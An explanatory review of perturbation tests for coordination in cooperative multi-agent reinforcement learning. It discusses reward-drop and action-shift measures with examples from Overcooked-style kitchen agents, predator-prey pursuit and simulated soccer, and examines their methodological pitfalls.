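# Testing whether learned agents coordinate by perturbing what they see of each other

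## How the test works and what it assumes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment. In cooperative versions, all the agents receive the same reward, so they succeed or fail as a team. Researchers study these teams in settings such as video games, simulated warehouses and traffic.

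A team may score well because its members respond to one another, or because each member has learned a job it can do while ignoring the rest. A fairly simple way to tell these apart is to give one agent false information about its partner, leave everything else unchanged, and measure how far the team's score falls.

### Observations, policies and the joint reward

*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) describes the standard setting. At each time step, all agents choose an action at the same time. The world then moves to a new state, each agent receives an observation of it, and the team receives a single number, the joint reward. An observation usually covers only part of the state, such as what lies within view, which is called partial observability.

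An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. A policy may use only the latest observation or the whole history of the agent's observations and actions. It may pick one action or assign a probability to each. In current work, the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights.

To judge a team, researchers let it play many episodes, that is, complete runs from start to finish, and average the total joint reward. Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026), in *Coordination Matters*, write this average as

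J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where R is the joint reward at step t, sₜ the state, aₜ the actions of all the agents together, and γ a number that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 1, J is simply the mean score of an episode.

The most common methods train the agents centrally and let them act separately. During training the learning algorithm may draw on anything, including the other agents' policies. Afterwards each agent has only its own observations to go on. For two agents with histories h₁ and h₂, Amato's formula for the joint policy is a product:

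π(a₁, a₂ | h₁, h₂) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × π₂(a₂ | h₂).

The product form means that, once both histories are given, one agent's choice carries no further information about the other's. So if the agents' actions vary together from one episode to the next, something in those histories must account for it, and an experimenter can try to remove the dependence by altering what the histories contain.

### Why a high score does not settle the question

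The joint reward combines the effects of every agent's actions. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) defines a coordination failure as one caused by incompatible choices rather than by one agent's inability to act well on its own. The paper concedes that its measure of failure, a total reward below some threshold, cannot distinguish the two. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) argues that high returns can also hide a failure to learn coordination.

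Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, give a clear case from Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. They counted useful handovers, in which one cook's action set up something that the other then used towards a finished soup, such as an onion left on the counter that the second cook put in the pot. In a kitchen where one cook could do the whole job alone, they paired an agent trained with a method called COLE with a copy of itself, and did the same with an agent trained with another method, HSP. Both pairs earned 120 points, but the COLE pair averaged 10.23 useful handovers and the HSP pair averaged 1.82.

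Reward is a decent guide to teamwork in tasks that require the agents to work together, but a poor one elsewhere. When the same researchers put human players alongside the agents, reward and useful handovers correlated at 0.81 in a kitchen where neither cook could finish alone, and at only 0.19 in a kitchen where one could. Even frequent handovers don't show that the agents are adapting to each other, since one cook could put onions on the counter by routine while the other picks up whatever is there.

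Cardei and colleagues found a similar gap in a simulation where agents choose among tasks spread over a map. When several agents clash by choosing the same task, the nearest one keeps it and the others stand idle for a step. In 121 of 276 comparisons between training methods, the two methods had mean returns within 1% of each other. In 38 of those 121, the amount of idling caused by clashes differed at least twofold. Penalising the agents that lost clashes cut one method's clash rate by 22.4%, while the return on the task itself changed by less than 0.4%.

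Counting clashes instead of points can mislead, because few clashes can also mean that the agents are doing very little. In a simulated warehouse, the same researchers trained one team that almost never got in its own way (a cancelled-movement rate of 0.0016) but delivered only 0.12 shelves per episode. Another team had a rate of 0.0227 and delivered 2.7. Watching the behaviour more closely helps, but finding out what the agents are responding to requires perturbing what they see of each other.

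### Coordination, independence and shared cues

From here on, coordination means that an agent's actions depend on what its partner does and that the team scores higher because of that dependence. Independent behaviour means that each agent acts the same way whatever its partner does. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a similar distinction, in which a team whose agents behave independently of one another is not coordinated.

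Many authors use "coordination" more broadly. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, also applies it to simulated pursuers that cannot observe each other and keep to fixed roles.

Counting how many agents act at once can show whether they choose independently. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) reports on a game with five agents in which three are needed to pull. Each agent pulled at the first step with probability 0.35. If they chose independently, exactly three would pull with probability 10 × 0.35³ × 0.65², or 0.18, and the observed share was 0.18. With three agents, two of them needed, the calculation gives 0.44 and the observed share was 0.46. These agents did not coordinate how many of them pulled, at least at the first step, which is the only one counted.

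Where actions do hang together, some piece of information must connect them. A shared cue is any information that can do this. It comes in two forms:

- A partner cue is what one agent can observe about the other, such as its position, the direction it faces or a message it sends.
- A public cue is something in the world that both agents observe, such as the health of a target or feedback given to the whole group.

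*Multi-Agent Coordination in Adversarial Environments through Signal Mediated Strategies* (2021) describes a game in which a public cue alone doubles a team's average score. Two teammates face an opponent who plays left or right, and they earn K points only if both match the opponent's choice. If they choose separately, they can do no better than pick at random, so both are right a quarter of the time and they average K/4. If a random device recommends the same side to both, they are right together half the time and average K/2.

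Neither teammate observes the other in this game. Each player follows the signal and would do so whatever its teammate did, so the result is not coordination in the narrower sense, although the paper calls it that. If an experimenter replaced one player's signal with a private coin toss, the average would drop back to K/4, just as it would if that player had been watching its teammate and could no longer see it. Anyone running the test therefore has to know whether the falsified input contains a shared signal or an observation of the teammate.

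### The procedure

1. Train the team in the ordinary way, preferably several times over, because separate training runs can settle on different ways of working.

2. Freeze the policies. If learning continued, the agents would adjust to the false information and the comparison would end up being between two different teams. Cardei and colleagues also switch learning off when they evaluate a team, and they repeat every experiment with five random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of a run).

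3. Choose a cue, and choose whose input to falsify.

4. Choose a replacement value to put where the true cue was. Zero is the simplest, as Grupen notes. One can also shift the true value by some amount, or use a value drawn from recorded play, which at least was a normal thing to observe at some point.

5. Replay many episodes with the true cue and many with the replaced one, from the same starting positions if the simulator allows it. This replacement is the perturbation. It changes the agent's input and leaves the world alone, so the partner still stands where it stood. If the policy has a memory, the false value has to be there at every step, or the agent can fall back on what it observed earlier.

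6. Compare the mean joint rewards. The difference is the reward drop:

   D = J(true cue) − J(replaced cue).

Grupen uses this difference to test agents in a simulated kitchen whose networks pass every decision through human-readable estimates. He averages the difference over 100 test episodes with five random seeds.

Security testers also falsify what agents observe. Gross and colleagues describe a line of such work that aims to find out how badly an attacker could degrade a team, and any damaging input will do for that purpose. In a test for coordination, however, the damage has to come from the loss of one particular piece of information, so the test depends heavily on steps 3 and 4.

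### Three teams at two stations

A toy example shows what the test can and cannot distinguish. Two agents, A and B, each go to the left or right station. They score 1 if they go to different stations and 0 otherwise. The experimenter replaces B's view of A with a coin toss.

| Team | A's rule | B's rule | J, true cue | J, replaced cue | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Picks at random | Looks at A, takes the other station | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
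| Two | Always left | Always right | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Three | Picks at random | Picks at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In team one, B avoids the station the coin indicates. The coin has nothing to do with where A is, so B ends up beside A half the time. In teams two and three, B never used its view of A, so the coin changes nothing.

A reward drop, D, of zero can therefore come from either a well-organised team or a disorganised one. Team two follows a fixed convention, a division of roles settled in training, which works perfectly without the agents watching each other. Team three has no arrangement at all, and its D is also zero. A reward drop should therefore always be reported with the unperturbed score.

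The result also depends on which agent's view the experimenter falsifies. For team one, D is 0.5 when B's view of A is false but 0 when A's view of B is false, because A picks at random regardless of what it sees. An experimenter who falsified only A's view would miss the coordination.

D also depends on the replacement value. Suppose that instead of a coin toss, B sees A on the left whenever A is on the right, and vice versa. B now joins A every time, J falls to 0, and D is 1. The drop is twice as large as with the coin toss, even though the policies and B's reliance on A are the same. D is therefore not a measure of how much the agents coordinate, and its values are not comparable between experiments that used different replacement values.

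D can be negative. If B had learned to follow A to the same station, the team would score 0 with the true cue and 0.5 with the coin toss, giving D = −0.5. B's actions would depend on A, but this dependence would lower the team's score, so it does not count as coordination.

Experiments estimate J from a finite number of episodes, so the estimate is noisy. For team three, with 100 separate episodes in each condition, the standard error of D is √(0.25/100 + 0.25/100), about 0.07. A measured drop of 0.1 would therefore not be unusual in a team whose agents ignore each other.

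### Whole episodes and single steps

Dependence can also be tested with less computation by giving the policy a state from recorded play, once with the true cue and once with the replacement, and comparing the two outputs without advancing the environment. The action shift is the change in the agent's action, or in its probabilities over actions. In team one, when A is on the left, B goes right with probability 1 given the true cue and 0.5 given the coin toss. In teams two and three, the probabilities do not change.

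The action shift measures only whether an agent responds to a cue. The B that follows A to the same station has just as large a shift as the B that avoids it. Replaying whole episodes also measures the consequences of the response, but it combines them all, because an early mistake can lead to later ones and the partner may react to the changed behaviour.

In a ten-step version of team one's game, the team scores a point for every step the agents spend apart, and B looks once, at the start, before choosing its station. With the true cue, the team scores 10. When the coin toss replaces B's view, the reward drop D depends on whether A can move. If both agents are stuck where they first stand, the team scores nothing in half of the episodes, and D is 5. If A can see B and moves away after one step together, the team loses one point in half of the episodes, and D is 0.5. B's action shift is the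 same in both versions, so the tenfold difference in D comes from A's ability to make up for B's mistake.

Comparing actions at a single step can miss effects that appear only later. Gross and colleagues accept a related limitation in their method for finding failures, which compares the agents' estimates of future reward in the opening state without falsifying any observations. This takes one pass through each network and no simulation, but it cannot detect trouble that emerges only later in an episode. Comparing actions in many recorded states would help, but those states all come from normal play, so they will tend to leave out the situations into which the false cue would have led the team.

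### The two inferences

Grupen treats a drop in joint reward as evidence of coordination, because if agents are coordinating, their joint reward should fall when one of them loses its information about the other. If the reward does not fall, he concludes that the agents are not "explicitly coordinating", by which he means directly using signals from each other.

The score may fall even if an agent doesn't depend on its partner, because the false input can disrupt the agent's behaviour in other ways. The score may also barely change even if an agent depends heavily on its partner, as happens with B when A steps aside in time.

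## Kitchen agents: removing information about a teammate

Chapter 4 of Grupen's thesis applies the reward-drop test to pairs of cooks in a simulated kitchen. Grupen, Omidshafiei and colleagues presented an earlier version in 2022 as *Concept-based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*. The kitchen experiment is probably the clearest example of the test, because all the information a cook can use about its partner passes through a few labelled numbers, which an experimenter can replace one at a time.

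### Policies that act on named concepts

An ordinary policy network turns an image into an action through layers of numbers that have no individual meaning. To hide the partner from such a network, an experimenter has to edit the image, which may also alter other things.

A concept bottleneck avoids this problem. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) describes concept bottleneck models as architectures that make predictions through intermediate concepts, ideally ones people can understand. In a medical example that Grupen cites, a network first estimates features of a knee scan, such as bone spurs, and then grades arthritis from those estimates alone.

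A concept bottleneck policy has the same two stages. Agent i receives an observation oᵢ, which consists of its own position and orientation and a picture of the 5 × 5 cells around it. The first stage turns the observation into concept estimates, ĉᵢ = f(oᵢ). The second stage, πᵢᵃᶜᵗ, chooses an action from these estimates and nothing else:

πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ) = πᵢᵃᶜᵗ(aᵢ | ĉᵢ).

In the kitchen, the concepts include each cook's position and orientation, and whether each cook holds a tomato, a dish or soup. The other concepts are the pot's location and progress, the number of tomatoes in it, and the positions of the tomatoes and dishes. The concepts about the other cook are partner cues. Those about pots and food are public cues, although the partner's actions can change them.

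During training the simulator supplies the true value of every concept, and the network learns to reduce a combined loss:

L = L_RL + λ L_C.

L_RL is the loss from PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. L_C is the sum of the errors in the concept estimates, and λ sets how much they count. With λ at 0.5 or below, the agents scored about as well as agents trained with plain PPO. Scores fell when λ was above 0.75, and at 5 or more they dropped to zero in all but the simplest kitchen. The experiments described below mostly used 0.1.

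Because of L_C, every cook learns to estimate its partner's position and orientation, whether or not this helps it to make soup. The reward-drop test is needed to find out whether the second stage uses the estimates. Grupen replaces an estimate ĉⱼ with another value c̄ⱼ and computes

E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, πᵢᵃᶜᵗ(ĉⱼ)) ] − E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, πᵢᵃᶜᵗ(c̄ⱼ)) ].

This is the reward drop D without any discounting of later rewards. The networks have no memory of earlier observations.

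Each estimate may carry information about more than the concept it is labelled with. A network trained on both losses at once could, for example, use tiny variations in its estimate of the pot's position to encode where the partner is. Replacing the partner concepts would then leave some partner information in place. *Universality and hidden information in concept bottleneck* describes a way to check for this by feeding in the true concept values and seeing whether performance drops. Grupen found only a slight drop, but he ran the check on agents from his river-cleaning experiment, not on the cooks.

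### Two teams in the same kitchen

The agents play Collaborative Cooking, a version of Overcooked from DeepMind's Melting Pot collection of multi-agent environments. To make a soup, they put three tomatoes in a pot, wait 20 steps, pour the soup into a dish and deliver it. The team earns 1 point for each tomato, 1 for pouring and 20 for delivery, so a complete soup is worth 24 points.

The training script from Google Research (2024) sets episodes to 100 steps by default. At that length, a pot could finish at most four soups. Most of the joint reward would come from a few deliveries, and a short delay could reduce the team's total by a whole soup.

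Grupen trained ten policies. The main test kitchen has tomatoes, dishes and pots on both sides, so one cook can make soup alone. Different training runs produced different ways of working. He tested each policy by replacing all the concepts about the partner at once.

In one team, the first cook stayed at the bottom of the kitchen and carried tomatoes to the pot, while the second stayed at the top, fetched dishes and delivered soup. The perturbation caused what the thesis calls a "catastrophic" drop in this team's reward. In another team, the cooks made soup separately on opposite sides of the kitchen, and the perturbation did no harm. The thesis shows the size of the drops in charts and describes one team of each kind, but it doesn't report how many of the ten policies were of each kind.

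The comparison between the teams shows that false partner information doesn't always disrupt this type of network. But it doesn't prove that the tomato carrier and the waiter were coordinating, because the two teams' networks have different weights, and an odd input can disrupt one network but not another.

### Which partner cue mattered

Grupen then replaced the partner concepts one at a time in policies that had learned to coordinate. Only replacing orientation made a difference, and it did so for both cooks. Been Kim, one of his co-authors, discussed the result in a Stanford lecture. In *Chasing my dreams to communicate with machines*, Kim (2023) calls orientation the "one and only factor for coordination" and asks "Why?"

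The waiter might use the tomato carrier's orientation to time its own trips. The carrier mostly faces south, towards the tomatoes, or east, towards the pot, so its orientation shows which part of its job it is doing. The thesis reports these directions but doesn't test this explanation.

Grupen also trained new agents without orientation among their concepts. These agents relied mainly on whether the partner was holding soup. Because they were new networks, this result can't confirm what the original agents were doing, but it shows that agents can learn to use another cue in place of orientation. He takes the reliance on a single cue as a sign that the agents' conventions are brittle, and as one reason such agents often do badly with unfamiliar partners.

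### Testing for lazy agents

A team can also earn reward while one of its members does nothing useful. *MEAL* (2025), a benchmark that documents several failures in Overcooked, explains that once one cook earns a substantial reward by itself, training puts little pressure on the other to find a useful role. Such a team's reward may not drop when the experimenter replaces its partner concepts, because the working cook does not need its partner.

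To detect a lazy agent, Grupen replaces the agent's concepts about itself, such as its position and orientation. An agent that cannot locate itself should stop doing useful work, so the team should lose whatever it was contributing.

He describes three teams. Reward fell sharply in the team where both cooks contributed, and stayed the same in the team where one cook did not move during the episode. In the third team, only one cook was productive but both shared a workspace, and reward fell by a small but noticeable amount.

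Grupen treats the size of the drop as a measure of how lazy an agent is. But in the team with the shared workspace, an unproductive cook that loses track of itself may wander into its partner's path, and the team then loses reward that the unproductive cook never helped to earn. A more direct test would be to remove the cook suspected of laziness and count how much soup the other one delivers.

### Kitchens that require two cooks

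Grupen also replaced the partner concepts in four kitchens and averaged the results over all the policies trained in each kitchen.

| Kitchen | What the layout allows | Reward with partner concepts replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Each cook has its own supplies and can work alone | Falls much less than in the impassable kitchen |
| Passable and asymmetric | Cooks can work alone, but passing items over the counter is faster | Falls significantly, but not to zero |
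| Impassable | Each cook can reach only some of the ingredients and must pass items across a divider | Falls to near zero for every policy |

The results match what the layouts require. This agreement has some value as a check because an experimenter can tell from the floor plan whether a kitchen needs two cooks. *NestRL* (2026) uses a similar design, splitting ingredients between the two sides so that neither cook can complete a recipe alone.

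A kitchen that needs two cooks doesn't necessarily need them to watch each other, though, since they can hand items over by routine. In the impassable kitchen, where neither cook can finish a soup alone, all deliveries stop if either cook stops working for any reason. In the basic kitchen, the other cook may be able to carry on. So the impassable kitchen would probably show the larger drop even if the false information had only confused the agents.

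The averages also don't show how individual policies behaved. An average loss of 50% could mean that half the policies lost all their reward or that every policy lost half. Grupen explains the result in the basic kitchen as a mixture of coordinated policies that fail and independent ones that don't. A chart of each policy's drop in reward would show whether the policies split that clearly into two groups.

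### Replacement values unlike anything in training

Suppose a unit in a cook's network computes max(0, 1 − x), where x is the partner's column, numbered from 1 to 5. During training the unit outputs 0 for every column, so it has no effect on the cook's actions. If an experimenter replaces x with 0, the unit outputs 1. If later layers turn that output into a step towards the wall, the cook stops making soup and D is large, even though the cook never responded to its partner's column in normal play.

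Here the zero is an out-of-distribution input, unlike any in training. Training never corrected the network's response to it, so the response may be arbitrary. The cooks' networks use units of this kind throughout, except in the concept layer.

Unfamiliar situations can stop a competent agent from working. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that trained agents stopped making progress when human players did things such as leaving plates on several counters. The agents stood in corners or repeatedly picked up an onion and put it down, although they could still perform every step needed to make more soup.

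Grupen tested this possibility for orientation, which the network represents as scores for the four compass directions. Using 100 recorded episodes with five random seeds, he found the direction that each cook's partner faced most often and averaged the scores that the cook's network produced for it. The cook had probably encountered this replacement value before. He then rearranged the scores to indicate the other directions, including some that the partner rarely faced. Reward fell whichever direction he used.

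If unfamiliar values had caused the whole drop, familiar ones should have done no harm, so the check is good evidence that the cooks really did rely on orientation. But it covers only orientation, not the comparison of the two teams, the laziness test or the results for the four kitchens, which all involved replacing several concepts at once.

A familiar value can also be part of an unfamiliar combination. If the tomato carrier faces south only at the tomato counter and east only at the pot, a network that always receives "facing south" will sometimes receive it together with "standing at the pot", a combination the cook has never seen.

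The following example, which is not from the thesis, shows how other replacement values would deal with this. Suppose the carrier spends half its time at the tomato counter, always facing south, and half at the pot, always facing east.

- **Zero.** Four zeros favour no direction. If the network normally gives a confident estimate, this input is unfamiliar wherever the carrier is standing.
- **Shuffled values.** The experimenter draws a direction from recorded play without regard to the present situation. South and east each come up half the time. Both are familiar, but in half of the steps the direction doesn't fit the carrier's position.
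- **Conditionally drawn values.** The experimenter draws a direction from recorded moments when the carrier was in the same position. The combination is always familiar. But the drawn direction is also always the true one, so D is 0 even if the waiter relies entirely on orientation.

If the carrier faced the usual direction for its position only 80% of the time, a conditional draw would differ from the true direction in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of steps, while a shuffled draw would still differ in 50%. Conditional drawing therefore measures only what orientation adds to the information in the carrier's position, so a small D would not mean that the waiter ignores its partner.

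A better test of whether a cook responds to its partner at all would replace all the partner concepts together, using values from a single recorded moment. The experimenter would choose a moment when the cook was in the same place and the pots were in the same state, so that the false partner would be one the cook could plausibly have met. The false partner would seem to jump around from one step to the next, but a network without memory cannot detect that.

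### Partners as obstacles

A cook may need to know where its partner is just to avoid walking into it. *CooT* (2025) explains in its instructions to human players that two cooks cannot occupy the same location. *MEAL* describes a deadlock in which one cook cannot put an onion in the pot because the other is stuck in a corner, blocking its way.

The problem is worse in some kitchens than in others. According to *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), cooks in the small Cramped Room kitchen play well by keeping the single pot in use without blocking each other. In Forced Coordination, where a counter separates the cooks, they must pass objects across it to succeed.

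Stepping around a partner counts as coordination under the earlier definition, but a cook would also step around a moving trolley. If the reward drops because of collisions, the drop is not evidence that the cooks divide up the recipe or time their work to fit together.

Collisions remain a possible explanation, even though replacing the partner's position alone did no harm in Grupen's experiment. A cook needs to know where its partner is to avoid it, but the tomato carrier's orientation also reveals roughly where it is standing, so the waiter could be using orientation to keep clear of the pot. In the river-cleaning experiment, replacing one agent's concepts did make it collide with an agent that it wasn't coordinating with.

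A scripted obstacle would show how much reward collisions can cost. This control is a suggestion, and Grupen did not run it.

1. Record the paths that the partner takes in normal play.
2. In the kitchen with duplicate equipment, train a single cook alongside a scripted figure that follows those paths but never touches the food. Include the figure's position and orientation among the cook's concepts.
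3. Replace the concepts about the figure, as in the original test, and measure the reward drop.

The figure never helps to make soup, so observing it helps the cook only to avoid collisions. If false information about the figure loses the cook 5 points per episode, while a real team loses 30 when its information is false, collisions are unlikely to account for most of the team's loss. If both lose about 30, collisions might account for all of it. The experimenter should also count blocked moves, because the cook and the figure may get in each other's way more or less often than two real partners do.

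An alternative that takes less work is to keep the original policies and let the cooks walk through each other during the test. If D stays the same when they can't block each other, the loss must come from something other than blocking.

### Cues that can stand in for each other

Suppose a waiter fetches a dish when its partner either faces the pot or stands next to it, and the partner always does both. If the experimenter falsifies only the partner's orientation or only its position, the other cue still prompts the waiter to fetch a dish. D is therefore 0 in both tests, although the waiter would never fetch a dish if both cues were false.

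Replacing the partner concepts one at a time can miss concepts that back each other up. Grupen's first test avoided this by replacing them all at once. His single-concept results are evidence that orientation mattered, but two of the remaining concepts could also have mattered if each made up for the loss of the other.

Kim lists five concepts for each agent: its position, its orientation, and whether it has a tomato, a dish or soup. These concepts can be replaced in 31 combinations, including 10 pairs. Testing them all at 500 episodes each would take 15,500 episodes, which is feasible in such a small game.

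An experimenter could also replace all five cues and then restore them one at a time to test whether each is sufficient without the others. Removing one cue tests only whether the team can manage without it.

Public cues are harder to handle. When a cook adds a tomato to the pot, the cook's partner can respond to the new number of tomatoes without any direct information about the cook. Grupen's test for coordination did not alter the pot concepts, so a team could coordinate through the pot without its reward dropping in the test.

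This is unlikely to explain the result for the team that worked separately, because its cooks stayed on opposite sides of the kitchen, but it would matter for a team that shared a pot. Replacing the tomato count as well wouldn't settle the question, because even a cook working alone needs to know when the pot is full.

### How well the detections were checked

Grupen concludes in his thesis that this method of detecting coordination is "accurate and reliable". Measuring its accuracy requires comparing the test's results with the correct answers. For the kitchen with duplicate equipment, the only other evidence he describes came from watching the agents play. He doesn't mention independent raters, labels assigned before the test, or a count of how often the test was wrong.

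Watching the agents is also a weak test of whether they respond to each other, since agents following a fixed convention can look the same. The four kitchen layouts provide a more independent check, but only of whether the task needs two cooks.

Ten policies are too few to support a strong claim about the test's reliability. Even classifying all ten correctly would not have been enough, because a method with a true accuracy of 74% would do that about once in twenty attempts.

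There are better ways to check such a method. Kim describes a companion project in which researchers grouped the recorded behaviour of hide-and-seek agents and compared the groups with labels people had already assigned. For the kitchen, an experimenter could script some cooks to react to their partners and others not to, so that the correct answers are known in advance, then train concept bottleneck policies to imitate both kinds and count how often the reward-drop test tells them apart.

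Later work has used related methods without repeating the kitchen test. *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also lets people change a trained team's concepts to diagnose failures of cooperation.

Other researchers have tested whether an agent encodes information about its partner. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) measures how well linear models can recover a partner's traits, such as speed or competence, from an agent's memory. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) measures how accurately an agent predicts its partner's next action. An agent could do well on either measure without using the information when it acts. For example, the cooks who worked separately had still learned to estimate each other's positions.

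## Pursuit and soccer agents: measuring changed actions instead of lost reward

Grupen judged the kitchen agents by how much reward the team lost. In separate studies published in 2019, researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory and at DeepMind had already falsified partner cues in much the same way, but they measured how far the agent's next action changed (the action shift). Their measures take less computation than the reward drop, but they don't show whether an agent's response to its partner helps the team.

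### Moving a teammate in a predator's view

Derrik Asher and colleagues introduced the Army method, state-space perturbation, in 2019, and Rolando Fernandez and colleagues applied it to a second task in 2021. *State-Space Perturbation to Assess Multi-Agent Coordination* (Zaroukian, Fernandez and Asher, 2024) describes both studies and gives the full procedure.

In the 2019 task, three predators chase one prey around a square arena. The researchers trained all four agents with MADDPG (Multi-Agent Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient), which trains agents centrally. Each predator's network receives the predator's own velocity and position, the prey's velocity and relative position, and the relative positions of the two teammates, and it outputs an acceleration. *Emergent Behaviors in Multi-Agent Target Acquisition* (Sharma, Zaroukian and colleagues, 2022) adds that in the group's version of the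 game, the predators share a reward whenever one of them collides with the prey, the prey has a slight physical advantage, and training lasts 100,000 episodes of 25 time steps.

After training, the experimenters record normal play. At each recorded step, they add a number to a teammate's relative position and pass the altered observation through the same network. The game does not continue from the altered action.

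To choose the numbers, they pool the horizontal and vertical distances between agents over all the recorded steps and take the 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 quantiles. (30% of the distances lie below the 0.3 quantile.) Distances to the left or downwards are negative, so the 0.5 quantile is close to zero. In the 2021 study, the five values were roughly −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3, in an arena 2 units wide.

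The experimenters shift the teammate's horizontal position, its vertical position, or both. Two teammates, five shifts and three choices of direction give 30 altered observations per predator at each time step. Six of the 30 use the 0.5 quantile and barely change where the teammate appears, so they mainly show the measure's value when almost nothing has changed.

A validity filter discards any false position outside the arena, whose coordinates run from −1 to 1. For a horizontal shift Q, the condition is

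−1 < Aₓ + Bₓ + Q < 1,

where Aₓ is the predator's own position and Bₓ is its teammate's position relative to it. A teammate at 0.8 can therefore move 0.3 to the left but not 0.3 to the right. As a result, leftward and rightward shifts cover partly different moments of play. The filter also doesn't check whether a teammate would plausibly be in that spot given where the prey is, so some inputs may still be out of distribution.

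### How a percentage can mislead

The experimenters convert each acceleration into a velocity, which is easier to interpret. Apart from damping and a speed limit, the new velocity is the old velocity plus the acceleration. They then compute, separately for the horizontal and vertical directions,

percent change = 100 × (v − v′) / v,

where v is the velocity with the true observation and v′ the velocity with the false one. Finally, they average the two directions.

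Both v and v′ start from the same previous velocity, so v − v′ reflects only the change in acceleration. But v also includes speed that the predator built up earlier. If a false teammate changes a predator's velocity by 0.02, the change is 200% of a baseline velocity of 0.01 but only 2% of a baseline velocity of 1.0, even though the network may have responded equally strongly in both cases.

Averaging the percent changes in the two directions causes another problem, because they keep their signs and can cancel. Suppose a predator is moving at 0.4 in both directions, and the false teammate changes this to 0.2 horizontally and 0.6 vertically. The percent changes are +50 and −50, which average to zero, even though the predator has turned about 27 degrees.

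Changes can also cancel over time, because the 2019 study took the median over all the steps before taking the absolute value. A predator that slows by 40% in half of the steps and speeds up by 40% in the other half could have a median of zero. A median can also miss rare responses. If a predator pays attention to its teammates only during the last tenth of a chase, at least 90% of its changes are zero, so the median is zero.

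Zaroukian and colleagues recognise the problem with small baseline velocities, noting that extreme percentages tend to occur when a velocity crosses zero. They suggest removing values more than three median absolute deviations from the median. The median absolute deviation is the median distance of the values from their median. For changes of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 200%, the median is 4 and the median absolute deviation is 1, so the rule removes the 200.

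This removes the most extreme values, but a predator's velocity also crosses zero when it reverses direction, possibly because of a teammate, so the rule could discard some of the moments that matter most. It also doesn't correct milder distortions. A change of 0.02 is 10% of 0.2 but only 2% of 1.0, and neither percentage is necessarily an outlier. The researchers did not filter out very small values, which they assumed were spread evenly across the five shifts.

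A simple alternative would be to divide the length of the change in velocity, √((vₓ − v′ₓ)² + (v_y − v′_y)²), by the predator's top speed. This number is never negative, so changes in different directions can't cancel, and it doesn't become very large when the predator is nearly still. For the predator that turned by 27 degrees, the length is 0.28 before dividing by top speed.

### Coordination profiles and link-node diagrams

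A coordination profile charts the typical percent change for each size of shift, with a separate line for each predator-teammate pair. A predator that ignores a teammate should produce a flat line at zero. If it responds to the teammate, the line should rise on either side of the 0.5 quantile, where the false position almost matches the true one.

A link-node diagram compares the two directions of influence within a pair. To find A's relative impact on B, the researchers add up B's typical changes over the five shifts of A's position, then divide by the corresponding sum for A when they falsify B's position instead. If B's changes add up to 30% and A's to 15%, A's relative impact on B is 2, as it would be if the sums were 2% and 1%. The diagram shows which agent responds more, but not how much either responds. A habitually slow predator also tends to have larger percent changes, so it looks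 more influenced than it is.

The 2021 study used the same method on two reconnaissance agents that try to enter a turret's goal region before the turret can hit them. The experimenters shifted each agent's position in the other's view and plotted the mean percent change instead of the median. The mean is more sensitive to extreme values, so the outlier rule matters more here.

The technical report charts the results of both studies but doesn't give the percentages in the text. Zaroukian and colleagues conclude that the method can quantify coordination between two agents' movements, and they leave the question of how well it agrees with other measures to future work. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier research in which teammates significantly influenced the actions of agents trained with MADDPG. They also cite evidence that separately trained teams behave differently even under identical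 conditions, so a profile of one team may not apply to another.

### Reacting to a teammate without needing it

All three predators chase the same prey, so a teammate's position is a rough clue to where the prey is. A network could learn to combine this clue with the prey's actual position. The predator would then change course when the experimenter moved the teammate, even if it could hunt just as well from the prey's position alone. The coordination profile would show a clear response that didn't benefit the team.

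Counting captures is one way to test whether the response matters. Sharma and colleagues counted them for predators scripted to ignore their teammates. A "Chaser" heads for the prey's current location at full speed, and an "Interceptor" heads for the closest point where it can cut the prey off. Each team played 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps against the same trained prey.

| Team | Collisions with the prey |
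|---|---|
| Three Chasers | 144 |
| Two Chasers and one Interceptor | 907 |
| One Chaser and two Interceptors | 1,109 |
| Three Interceptors | 1,377 |
| Three trained predators | 99,700 |

The trained predators averaged about 100 collisions per episode, compared with 1.4 for the best scripted team. This doesn't show how much of the gap comes from coordination, because each trained predator may simply be a better hunter than a scripted one.

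A fairer comparison would use the trained predators in both conditions and, in one of them, supply false teammate positions throughout the episode. If the predators still collided with the prey nearly 99,700 times, their reactions to one another would be adding very little, even if the percent changes in their actions were large. A sharp drop in collisions would be evidence that they need accurate information about their teammates, provided the false positions were similar enough to those seen in training not to disrupt the networks by being unfamiliar.

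### Soccer players that can run through each other

Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, trained simulated soccer players in teams of two. Each player is a sphere with a head and two fixed arms. It can accelerate, turn and jump, and it chooses a new action every 0.05 seconds. A match ends at the first goal or after 45 seconds.

The researchers switched off contact between players, so a player never has to avoid bumping into its teammate. This removes the moving-obstacle explanation that complicated the kitchen results.

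Each training match used four agents chosen at random from a population of 32. A player therefore couldn't rely on a division of roles worked out with one regular partner, although the whole population could still have settled on common habits. Besides rewards for scoring and penalties for conceding, players received small rewards for running towards the ball and for moving it towards the opponents' goal. The weights on these rewards changed during training.

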